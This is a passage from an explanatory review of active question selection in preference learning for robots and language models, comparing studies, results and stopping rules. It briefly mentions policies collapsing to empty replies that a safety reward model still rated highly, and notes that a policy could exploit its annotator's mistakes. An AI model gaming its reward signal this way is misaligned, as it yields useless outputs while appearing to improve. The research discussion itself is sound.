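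The ranking of selection rules also depended on the algorithm used to train the policy. With a different algorithm, random selection scored 87.0 on the small maze and 41.1 on the medium maze, while selection by disagreement scored 54.8 and 33.1. Selection by information gain, with the same kind of ensemble, scored 100.4 and 115.4, although under the original algorithm it had scored about the same as random selection on the medium maze. A ranking that changes this much with a later training step is a poor guide to which rule to use.

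### When does the gain arrive?

The accuracy figures are more consistent than the policy scores. Averaged over the five tasks, active selection led random selection by only 1.6 points after five rounds but by 5.3 points after ten. An ensemble's disagreements are a poor guide to which comparisons to choose until it has trained on some answers, because at first its members differ mainly in their random starting weights.

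Each experiment therefore began with random comparisons, five for the mazes and 50 for the running robot. Shin and colleagues varied this number for the running robot and found that selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement had the largest advantage over random selection at 50. They suggest that 25 comparisons are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 random ones are enough to train a good reward model. If so, active selection helps most midway through learning, when the ensemble's disagreement is a useful guide to what the model has yet to learn but random comparisons have not yet produced a good reward model.

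This account doesn't easily explain the small maze result. The maze's policy scores in the table come from the fifth round, when the two reward models were equally accurate, yet the policy from active questions scored 15 points higher. Either active questions had improved the reward in places that affected the policy but weren't captured by the accuracy test, or three runs were too few for a reliable average.

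### A better learner or better questions?

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of representing uncertainty, each with actively and randomly selected questions. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, is meant to bring the careful probability updates used for small reward models to neural networks.

The network in their main experiments has more than 4,000 weights, too many to track together cheaply. PreferenceEKF reduces the problem in four steps:

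1. Train the network on eight comparisons and save its weights at regular intervals.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the weights moved, and allow later changes only along those directions.
3. Describe the uncertainty about the position along the 200 directions with a bell curve, and update the curve after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements.
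4. Draw 100 networks from the curve and use them to compute the information gain of each candidate.

In step 3, the filter shifts its estimate in proportion to the difference between the answer and the predicted probability. It treats the Bradley–Terry curve as a straight line near the current estimate, which keeps each update quick. It also uses only the newest answer, whereas the other methods retrain on all the data so far. Learning with PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as with an ensemble.

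The experiments covered 12 sets of recordings of simulated walking robots, robotic hands and mazes. In each run, the learner asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and the researchers ran each set with 12 random seeds. They scored each method by the area under its learning curve, which is higher when the reward model predicts held-out answers well throughout the 60 questions. The table shows how much choosing questions actively, by information gain, added to that score.

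| Representation of uncertainty | Gain from active questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Bell curve around one trained network (Laplace approximation) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with weights switched off at random (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

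The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if active questions made no real difference. Active questions clearly helped the ensemble but not dropout. This agrees with Shin and colleagues, who found that dropout often did worse than random selection. Zhou and Biyik conclude that active questions did only about as well as random ones for PreferenceEKF.

Yet PreferenceEKF was one of the two best learners overall. With active questions, it scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble but only 0.01 higher than its own random version. PreferenceEKF with random questions must therefore have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with actively chosen ones, so changing the learner affected the score more than changing the questions.

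PreferenceEKF may have gained less from active selection than the ensemble partly because it started with better predictions. Zhou and Biyik report that it often predicted much better than the other methods straight after the eight warm-up comparisons, and they suspect that it had overfitted those comparisons less. A learner that makes fewer mistakes has less to gain from questions chosen to correct them. The area score covers the whole curve, so it cannot show whether the ensemble's larger gain came early or late.

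The selection rule mattered here too. Zhou and Biyik also tried ensemble disagreement and answer entropy. Information gain was the only rule under which all five active learners did at least as well as their versions with random selection.

Although the reward models differed, the policies trained on them performed similarly for all the active methods, matching or falling slightly below policies trained on the true reward. The benchmark may partly explain this, since it includes the same families of recordings on which Shin and colleagues had found that even a constant reward can produce a good policy.

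### Does the number of reward parameters decide it?

With four weights, a learner can track its uncertainty accurately from the first question by sampling many plausible sets of weights. The information from each new random question also falls quickly. By the d/(2n) law, the 15th random comparison carries roughly 0.19 bits, although 15 is too few for the law to be exact. Both facts favour active selection early on. The mini-golf study, which used two features, fits this pattern, with active questions visibly ahead after only 15 answers.

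When a reward model has thousands of weights, the learner's estimate of its uncertainty is rough, and answers to random pairs stay informative for longer. Even the 200 directions that PreferenceEKF tracks far outnumber its 60 questions, so many random pairs should still provide new information at that stage. This would help explain why choosing the pairs added so little.

But the number of parameters can't fully explain the difference, because the ensemble had even more weights to learn and still gained clearly from active selection on the same tasks with the same number of questions. Active selection seems to need a learner that still makes mistakes but can roughly locate them. The dropout model apparently couldn't locate its mistakes, and PreferenceEKF may have left too few to find within 60 questions.

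None of these experiments shows that active selection leads to a better reward model in the long run. They used few comparisons, and the advantage shrank when Shin and colleagues started with more random ones. That early advantage may still be all that matters to a developer who can collect only a few dozen answers from each user.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulated annotators suit the learners unusually well. In the 2019, 2020 and 2026 experiments, the annotator followed the same kind of choice model that the learner assumed, so the learner had the right form for the noise in the answers. Shin and colleagues used an annotator that made no mistakes, so their learner could ask about close calls without getting noisy answers. Real people make other kinds of mistakes, and a learner that assumes the wrong kind of noise may choose its questions badly.

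The candidate pools were also large and clean. If 2% of pairs are highly informative, a pool of 150,000 contains 3,000 of them, far more than 60 questions can use, while a pool of 100 contains two. Pools made with random actions also include many uninformative pairs, which random selection keeps drawing and active selection avoids. Active selection's advantage in such tests may come partly from skipping pairs that a simple filter could have removed. Random selection from a varied pool would be a harder baseline to beat.

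Pool size was a problem when Shin and colleagues tested their method with people. Retraining the ensemble between questions was too slow to do while a participant waited, so six people each answered 100 random questions about a maze in advance. The program then selected 15 of those answers to learn from. The policies scored 119.8 on average with random selection and 117.3 with selection by disagreement, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. When the researchers pooled all 600 answers, random selection scored 122.5 and disagreement scored 122.6.

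They attribute the result to the small pools. This is plausible but untested, because the larger pool also mixed six people's answers, and active selection only tied with random selection there. Zhou and Biyik tested their five methods on labels from crowdsourced annotators, and none predicted the labels well. They blame differences in taste between annotators, which a model of one person's reward function cannot represent, even with better questions.

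## Does active selection beat random selection for language models?

Active selection has beaten random selection in several experiments with language models and lost in others. It has done best when a separate reward model learned from the annotators' answers and the selection rule estimated uncertainty about the reward. Nearly all the answers in these experiments came from simulated annotators. Two studies from 2026 that collected comparisons while the policy trained reached opposite conclusions.

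### From no gain to a tenfold gain

In an early attempt, Gleave and Irving (2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*) found that choosing comparisons by the uncertainty of an ensemble of reward models worked no better than choosing them at random. They trained the ensemble on top of a single pretrained language model. Each member started with different random weights in its last layer and learned from its own resample of the comparisons.

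The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors. The ensemble was therefore only slightly more likely to misrank pairs on which its members disagreed. Gleave and Irving suggested that a useful ensemble might need several separately trained language models.

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a large gain, although their ten small networks also shared one language model. That model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the selection rule picked two of them for a simulated annotator to compare. The random baseline took two responses from Gemini Nano. To test each reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of 100 responses to a new prompt. The annotator then compared that pick with one ordinary response.

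Random selection took 30,000 comparisons to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. A rule that favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty did better than random selection but worse than double Thompson sampling. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing good responses, which the reward model had to tell apart in the test, and the rest from the uncertainty estimates.

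The tenfold figure may overstate the advantage of active selection. Win rates were levelling off by the end of the experiment, so a small lead in win rate corresponded to a large saving in comparisons. The reward models also trained on only the latest 3,200 comparisons at any time. Random selection might have done better if its reward model had trained on all 30,000 together.

The annotator was noisy, giving the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time. If every question were equally noisy, it would give its more common answer about 74% of the time, and each answer would carry at most 0.18 bits of information.

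### Can active selection train better reward models?

Dwaracherla and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only the reward model. Two later studies did the same. One of them, *Reviving The Classics*, used fixed features from three language models with two to eight billion parameters and had larger reward models answer the comparisons. It compared seven active rules with an eighth method, apparently random selection.

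The two versions of D-optimal design did best, both at ranking 500 responses to a prompt and at picking the best one. They beat the entropy rule and a "maximum difference" rule, which picks the pair with the largest predicted gap in reward. The other methods also varied more between repeated runs. The paper presents these results as curves and does not report the number of labels saved.

Zhao and Jun tested a simple rule that scores each pair as follows:

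score = margin of error − size of the estimated reward difference

Like the ratio in their theory, this score favours pairs whose winner is still in doubt, which can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a reward difference of 1 and the other has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new rule needs about 200 comparisons to find every winner, while a rule that reduces the largest margin of error needs about 10,000 because it keeps sampling the easy pairs after their winners are clear.

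The new rule led to more accurate predictions of human choices in the HH-RLHF dataset than random selection and four active rules did, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design improved quickly at first and then slowed. A rule that always selects the pair of responses judged most evenly matched started slowly but eventually came close to the new rule's accuracy.

Zhao and Jun then had each reward model choose the best of eight responses from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two larger reward models judged the choices. On average, both favoured the new rule over all five alternatives at every number of labels tested, though some of the leads were within the margin of error.

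An active rule can also do worse than random selection. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, the model trained with the closest-call rule could confidently predict the winner of far fewer pairs than with any other method. The hard pairs all depended on nearly the same combination of features, so the rule kept selecting pairs that tested that combination and too few that tested others.

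Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, claim about 86% greater data efficiency than random selection, but their experiment involved no language model. They simulated 100 items with hidden scores and estimated those scores from comparisons. Their best method uses the results so far to choose the next round's pairs, as a Swiss chess tournament does. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random selection needed more than 17,500 to overtake it.

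The method's pairing rule is called information gain, but its formula, p(1 − p), measures only how unpredictable the answer is. The method also learns a separate score for each item, whereas a reward model has to score responses it has never seen, and one comparison can change its scores for many other responses. The 86% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many labels active selection would save for a language model.

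### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained the policy as well as the reward model. They started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model already fine-tuned on good answers. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its choices had the noise that the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

The 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and each prompt supplied one comparison. The researchers tested four methods.

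| Method | Policy that writes the responses | Responses the annotator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two at random |
| Periodic | A new policy after every 25,600 comparisons | Two at random |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 comparisons | Two at random from 16 |
| Information-directed | The current policy, updated after every 64 comparisons | The pair from 16 with the highest variance in predicted preference |

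Each policy's win rate was the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the annotator would prefer the policy's response to the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000.

### How much of the gain comes from selection?

The tenfold figure combines the benefit of comparing new outputs with the benefit of choosing which ones to compare. The online method separates the two because it updates the policy just as often and also generates 16 responses per prompt, but picks the two to compare at random.

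The information-directed method outperformed the online one. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and active selection each bring "enormous gains in data efficiency". But they show the win rates only as curves and don't calculate how many labels selection saved compared with the online method, so we don't know how much of the tenfold gain came from selection.

The comparison between these two methods is fairly well controlled. Their reward models have different output layers, but the researchers found that the larger layer did not help the other methods. A more important complication is that the policy also trains directly on the pair the annotator has just compared. Active selection therefore changes which responses the policy trains on, and some of its benefit may come from this change rather than from more informative answers.

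The gap between offline and online training may have other causes too. The online method trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, whereas the offline method uses a random pair. The online method also uses an "affirmative nudge", which adds a small positive amount to each response's weight in the policy update. Before the nudge, that weight is the response's predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a response with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while, but then the policy's win rate dropped sharply.

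The same annotator supplied the training answers and judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the annotator's mistakes would have scored well.

### Where the 1,000-fold figure comes from

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million comparisons with their method would match one billion with the offline method. They ran neither experiment. Instead, they fitted this formula separately to each method's results:

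win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, a sets the starting point of the curve, and b determines how fast the win rate approaches 100%.

Let k be the information-directed method's value of b divided by the offline method's. The two win rates are equal when the number of offline comparisons is proportional to n^k, so the gain is proportional to n^(k−1). If the gain is exactly 10 at 20,000 comparisons, then at one million, which is 50 times as many, it is 10 × 50^(k−1). The table shows how strongly the projection depends on k.

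| k | Projected gain at one million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 71-fold |
| 2 | 500-fold |
| 2.18 | 1,000-fold |

A small error in the fitted curves would greatly change the projection. The researchers had enough prompts for only 200,000 comparisons, so they had to extend the offline curve to one billion, about 5,000 times as many as they had measured.

The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. On a prompt that the starting model already answers as well as possible, a better policy can only tie, so the real limit must be lower. The offline method may level off below a win rate that the information-directed method reaches. No number of offline comparisons would then reach that win rate, and a ratio between the numbers of comparisons the two methods need would have no meaning.

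Even an accurate projection would not measure what selection alone could save, because the offline method lacks the benefits of online training as well.

### A rule that lost to random selection

Oh and colleagues also compared responses from the current policy, but found no consistent gain from actively choosing among them. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions), with about 10,000 prompts per task. The annotators ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5. In between were Skywork, a strong reward model, and Beaver, a reward model trained for safety.

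The policies learned by DPO. The active rule, which follows a method that Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024, works in two steps:

1. Keep the prompts on which the policy's output entropy is highest, meaning that the policy gave its own responses a low probability on average.
2. Among the responses to those prompts, pick the pairs with the largest implicit reward difference, which is how much more DPO has raised the probability of one response than of the other.

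Neither step measures uncertainty about the reward. If a user asks for a cat's name, the policy may suggest hundreds, so its output entropy is high even if it has already learned which names people like. A large implicit reward difference means that the model already predicts the answer confidently, so by its own estimate the answer carries little information. Asking about such pairs helps mainly if the model is often confidently wrong. At the start, the policy is identical to DPO's reference model, so every difference is zero and the second step cannot distinguish between pairs.

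Oh and colleagues tested 27 combinations of task, policy and annotator, with three runs of each method. The table shows how often each method had the higher average win rate against the starting model, as judged by the annotator. The last column gives the difference in win rate, averaged over the combinations.

| Annotator | Active higher | Random higher | Average difference, active minus random |
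|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 0 | 6 | −7.6 points |
| Skywork | 5 | 4 | +0.5 points |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | +7.5 points |
| DeBERTa | 2 | 7 | −4.5 points |

Random selection did better in 17 of the 27 cases, including all six with a GPT-5 annotator. On general instructions, those annotators preferred the actively trained policies to the starting model only 49–52% of the time, so these policies had barely improved, compared with 53–58% for policies trained on random pairs. The largest gap with a GPT-5 annotator was on harmlessness, where Qwen3-1.7B reached 85% with random pairs and 66% with active ones, and repeated runs differed by only about a point.

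The active rule also took 20.2 times as long as random selection, with each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy taking 181 seconds instead of 9. This delay matters more when a program answers the questions than when people do. If a cycle collected 64 answers from a person who needed a minute for each, the extra computation would add less than 5% to the total time. Saving a few answers would then make active selection worthwhile, but in most of these experiments it saved none.

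### Does active selection prevent collapse?

Some of the policies collapsed during training. In one run with Gemma-2B on harmlessness, replies shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 sampled replies were empty. Beaver still preferred this policy to the starting model more than 70% of the time, even though empty replies, while harmless, are useless.

Active selection seemed to prevent a loss of accuracy when Gemma-2B was trained on this task. With Beaver as the annotator, the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell by 9.6 points under random selection and rose by 0.1 under active selection. With DeBERTa, it fell by 12.4 points under random selection and by 0.4 under active selection. The policies trained with active selection also had higher average win rates, by 21 points with Beaver and 19 with DeBERTa.

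Each method had only three runs, so one collapse can produce such an average. For random selection with Beaver, the average and spread that Oh and colleagues report would both fit a fall of about 28 points in one run and no change in the other two. They suggest that active selection may reduce variation in fragile settings rather than speed up learning.

Active selection did not consistently prevent large losses of accuracy. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 cases under random selection and in three under active selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions with DeBERTa, random selection caused no loss. If both methods were equally prone to such falls and the nine falls were independent, at least six of the nine would occur under random selection about a quarter of the time. Neither method lost much accuracy with any GPT-5 annotator, so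 a better annotator may protect accuracy more dependably than active selection does.

### Which differences explain the results?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | What the selection rule uses | What learns from the answers | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Ensemble uncertainty | Reward model | No gain |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Uncertainty about which response is best | Reward model | Same win rate with about a tenth of the labels |
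| Zhao and Jun | Uncertainty about which response wins | Reward model | Higher accuracy |
| Asghari and colleagues | Variance in predicted preference | Reward model, which trains the policy | Higher win rate |
| Oh and colleagues | Output entropy and implicit reward difference | Policy, through DPO | No consistent gain |

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The current policy's responses may be so informative that a random pair is good enough, and modern language models may have learned so much in pretraining that they need little further guidance. Neither can be the whole explanation, because selection helped in the experiments of Asghari and colleagues. Their online baseline also used random pairs of the current policy's responses, and their model was larger than any that Oh and colleagues trained.

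A poor annotator is not a convincing explanation either, because when Oh and colleagues varied the annotator, active selection did worst with models from the GPT-5 family. The annotator could still explain part of active selection's success in the DeepMind experiments, because the annotator there followed exactly the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumed.

There is better evidence that the quality of the uncertainty estimate matters. Dwaracherla and colleagues held the prompts, candidate responses and annotator fixed, and found that rules with uncertainty estimates could learn much faster than the best rule without them. But infomax used the same kind of network as double Thompson sampling and later fell far behind it, so a good estimate is not enough if the rule selects for the wrong information.

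The estimate also depends on the reward model itself. *RewardUQ* compared common methods and found that the model's size and initialization had the largest effect on a combination of accuracy and calibration. This could help explain why Gleave and Irving got a poor estimate using one shared language model, while Dwaracherla and colleagues also shared one and got a useful estimate. Neither study tested that explanation.

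Using DPO may also matter. In Asghari and colleagues' method, each batch of 64 answers updates the reward model, which then grades 512 ordered pairs of responses to train the policy, so one informative answer can influence many responses. With DPO, the policy learns only from the pairs that the annotator judged, so each pair must itself be a good training example. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, in which active selection improved DPO policies, suggests that the two responses in a good example differ widely in quality. Oh and colleagues' rule also favors pairs with a gap, but that gap measures what DPO has already taught the policy, which may have little to do with quality.

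Asghari and colleagues found that online training without a reward model was not competitive in their setting, but they did not compare active and random selection for that kind of training. A direct test would apply their variance rule to DPO, or the entropy rule to their system, but neither study did this.

The methods also differ in how they treat prompts, and the effect of this difference is untested. The DeepMind systems collect one comparison for every prompt and select only the responses. The entropy rule discards prompts on which the policy's outputs vary little, which could leave the policy with a narrower set of tasks to learn from. Oh and colleagues did not test the two steps of their rule separately, and Asghari and colleagues list the choice of prompts as future work.

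The answer also depends on how success is measured. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues measured only win rate. Oh and colleagues also ran standard tests, without which they would have missed some of the collapses. The DeepMind studies may not have had such collapses, since their annotators were much larger than the models they judged, but a win rate from the same annotator could not have revealed any.

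Little of the evidence comes from human labelers. People supplied the labels in Zhao and Jun's main experiment, but they did so long before any rule chose the pairs. In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues, programs supplied all the labels. People may find actively selected pairs harder to judge than random ones, and their extra mistakes could cancel some of the gain from active selection.

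## What can a learner do when the remaining comparisons say little?

The simplest option is to stop asking. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give every query a cost in bits, and the learner picks the query with the highest value of

information gain − cost

The learner stops asking when even the best query has a negative value after subtracting the burden on the person answering. That burden can reflect the person's time, repetition or how hard the question is to interpret.

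If every question takes the same amount of the person's time, the learner can stop when the information in an answer falls to a fixed threshold. With ten weights and random comparisons, the d/(2n) law gives 0.01 bits per answer after about 720 comparisons. A learner with a threshold of 0.01 bits would stop there, and one with a threshold of 0.005 bits would continue to about 1,440.

The researchers tested the rule on their four simulated tasks. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the point where the alignment score levelled off and recorded the cost that would have stopped the learner there. They then used the average of these costs for 100 new users. In all four tasks, the learner's total information minus total cost came close to the best possible. But calculating alignment requires the true weights, so a designer with real users would have to set the cost some other way. The test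 also scored the rule by the same quantity it is designed to maximise, so a good score does not show that the robot had learned enough to do its job.

### A case where the rule stops too early

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that a learner should stop exactly when the best query has a negative value, meaning that its information is less than the penalty for asking it. The robot that had to learn which aspect of carrying plates its user cared about, and in which direction, is a counterexample. Its best first question provides 0.531 bits, so with a penalty of 0.6 bits per question, it would stop at once under this rule. But asking about the menus and then about the matching pair of clips would gain it 1.431 bits for a total penalty of 1.2, a net gain of 0.23 bits. The rule leads to this mistake for any penalty between 0.531 and about 0.716 bits per question.

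The proof assumes that no later question can carry more information than the best one available now. That assumption fails here because the robot chooses its second question after seeing the first answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that information gain is "not adaptive submodular", so the assumption can fail, but it repeats the theorem. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) repeats it too.

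Half of the theorem still holds. The rule never continues too long by its own measure, because it asks a question only when doing so brings a net gain on average. It is also a good guide to when to stop, provided no question is useful mainly for making another more informative. This is usually the case late in learning with a weighted-sum reward, because one answer then barely changes how informative the other questions are. A cautious learner could also check whether any pair of questions is worth asking before it stops, which would have caught the mistake in the plate example.

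### Checking a confident model

The stopping rule depends on the learner's own estimate of information gain, so if every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, the learner may stop without correcting it.

A developer can check for this by drawing random pairs from the current policy's outputs, asking people to compare them and keeping the answers out of training. If the model predicts a 95% preference on each of 200 such pairs, people should disagree with it on about 10, give or take 3. If they disagree on 30, the model is badly overconfident, and its average loss is 0.49 nats instead of the expected 0.20. A sample of 20 pairs would be too small, because the same disagreement rate would produce only three disagreements, and a well-calibrated model would have at least that many about 8% of the time.

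Repeated labels help with the opposite problem, when the model predicts 50% for many pairs and it is unclear whether more data would help. The developer can have two people judge each pair independently. If they agree only half the time, their answers carry no information about which output people in general prefer. If they agree 82% of the time, each answer could still carry at least 0.53 bits for a learner able to use it. The model may then need better features or more capacity, and more comparisons alone may not help. Asking the same person twice also distinguishes carelessness from differences in taste, since people who repeat their own choices but disagree with each other probably have different reward functions.

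### Asking for a ranking

A person can also give a richer answer. The table shows the most information that each kind of answer can carry on average.

| Answer | Maximum information | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 bit | Read two outputs |
| Better of two, or "about equal" | 1.6 bits | Read two outputs |
| Five-step strength of preference | 2.3 bits | Read two outputs and judge the size of the gap |
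| Best of four | 2 bits | Read four outputs |
| Ranking of four | 4.6 bits | Read four outputs and put them in order |

Four outputs have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them can carry about 4.6 bits (log2 24). Sorting them can take five pairwise decisions, so each decision still yields at most about one bit. Ranking mainly saves reading, because a person reads four outputs instead of the ten in five separate pairs.

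The maximum information a ranking can carry matters little once the model can predict most of the order. Suppose a person ranks four options by picking the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two, with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the learner expects all four to be equally good and has a small, independent uncertainty about each, the ranking carries about 3.8 times as much information as comparing one pair. Picking only the best of four carries 1.5 times as much as one pair. So when comparing a pair carries only 0.007 bits, a ranking carries about 0.027 bits.

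Bıyık describes another kind of richer question, for people whose preferences change with experience. A driver may let another car merge, become frustrated and refuse to let the next one in. In separate comparisons, these choices look like noise. His query shows an opening scene, then asks the person to choose between two continuations, and then between two continuations of the one they chose. The learner can use the sequence to model how the first experience affected the second choice, though the person has to watch a longer scene and answer twice.

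### Strength of preference and response time

Asking how strongly someone prefers an output helps most when the winner is obvious. Suppose the learner estimates a reward difference of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A plain comparison then carries only 0.008 bits. If the person instead reports the difference on a slider, with a typical error of 1, the answer carries

½ log2(1 + 0.5²/1²) = 0.16 bits

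That is about 20 times as much. The calculation assumes that the learner knows how the person uses the slider. In practice, one person may choose "much better" where another would choose "slightly better", so the learner has to use some of the information to work out each person's scale.

Response time may reveal the strength of a preference without any extra work for the annotator. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The usual explanation is the drift–diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. In the version used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward difference d and the thresholds are at +½ and −½. The chance of choosing the better output is then σ(d),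 exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model, and

average response time = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better output | Average response time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |

As the reward difference grows from 3 to 5, the choice probability rises by only four percentage points, but the average response time falls by a third. The reward difference equals the gap between the two choice probabilities divided by twice the average response time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses this relation to argue that response times let a model adapt to people with unfamiliar reward functions when two-way labels alone cannot.

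The theory leaves out much of what determines response times in practice. Annotators take longer over long replies, and they get interrupted. A developer would have to correct at least for the length of the replies and each annotator's usual speed.

### The "about equal" option

Letting people mark two outputs as "about equal" takes little extra effort. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can readily perceive:

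P(A) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − δ)

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

P(B) follows the same formula as P(A) with the outputs swapped. When δ is zero, nobody answers "about equal" and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The table uses δ = 1, as in their main simulations, and assumes that the learner's uncertainty is small.

| Average reward difference | Chance of "about equal" | Information compared with a two-way answer |
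|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 1.15 times |
| 1 | 38% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 10% | 2.3 times |

An "about equal" option adds the most information, in relative terms, when the learner predicts a clear winner, because that answer then suggests that the difference is smaller than predicted.

In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, the "about equal" option sped up learning on all four tasks, whether the learner chose questions by information gain or by volume removal. It also consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. To test whether fewer mistakes explained the whole improvement, the researchers ran a version that discarded every "about equal" answer. Keeping those answers improved learning on the driving, capsule and Fetch tasks but made very little difference on the simple mathematical system.

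In another test, each simulated user had a different threshold between 0 and 2, and the learner did not know these thresholds. The option still helped, though less than when the learner knew the threshold. But the study with real people did not include the option, so these results come only from simulated users.

### Adding a demonstration

When comparisons carry little information, a person can instead show the robot what to do. A demonstration involves a series of decisions, so it can carry much more than one bit. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) first use demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward weights, then refine the estimate with actively chosen comparisons. They assume that a person is more likely to demonstrate movements with a higher reward, but they let each demonstration shift the estimate only slightly because controlling a robot is hard.

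In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the reward function as well as a larger number of comparisons alone.

| Task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration | Comparisons needed after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | 10 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 | 10 |
| Reaching with a Fetch robot | 20 | 10 |

One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. On the Fetch task, however, starting with three demonstrations led to slower learning than starting with one, though still better than starting with none. The researchers explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on this task, and that several poor ones made the learner confident in the wrong weights. A program generated the demonstrations from the true reward, so these figures do not reflect the mistakes people make with the controls.

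The researchers also argue that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, but a learner that already has one can choose better questions. This argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it has the same weakness as the stopping proof, because the best question at each step need not lead to the best series. In simulations with up to 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only by a small margin. Leaving it out did much more harm than delaying it, especially when there were few questions. A demonstration can therefore still help after the last question.

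Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the robot trained with comparisons. The robot trained only on demonstrations often did not reach for its goal, because it had learned to avoid obstacles too strongly and in one test an obstacle was closer than in training.

Both methods were demanding for participants. Many struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and the program took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting. Participants did not find the combined method significantly easier than the other. The study had no group that used comparisons alone, so it does not show how much the single demonstration helped.

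### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

For language models, a developer can let a program label the easy pairs and save people's time for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, do this in repeated rounds:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, following written instructions.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
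3. They keep the labels with strong agreement and reverse those with strong disagreement. People label some of the doubtful pairs in between, starting with those where the reward model disagrees most.
4. They train a new reward model, usually counting each human label four times and leaving out many of the doubtful machine labels.

On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The accuracy gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as when people labelled random pairs on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on Reddit summaries.

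Xu and colleagues then used the reward models to label the full datasets and trained policies with DPO. The table shows how often the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's answers to those of the fine-tuned model the policy started from.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
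| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The "human" labels in these experiments had been corrected with a reward model. The researchers trained it on the existing labels, then reversed every label that contradicted its ranking, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summary data. They did this to remove annotators' mistakes, and policies trained on the corrected labels did have higher win rates. But every training label then matched one reward model's ranking, so the labels no longer had the noise that makes close calls uninformative. With real annotators, many of the doubtful pairs would probably be close calls, and 6–7% might not be enough.

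How the method uses human answers matters as much as which pairs people label. In a test on HH-RLHF that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method reached 87.7% accuracy. When the researchers counted each human label only once and kept the doubtful machine labels, the few human labels had little effect among so many machine labels, and accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% without any human labels.

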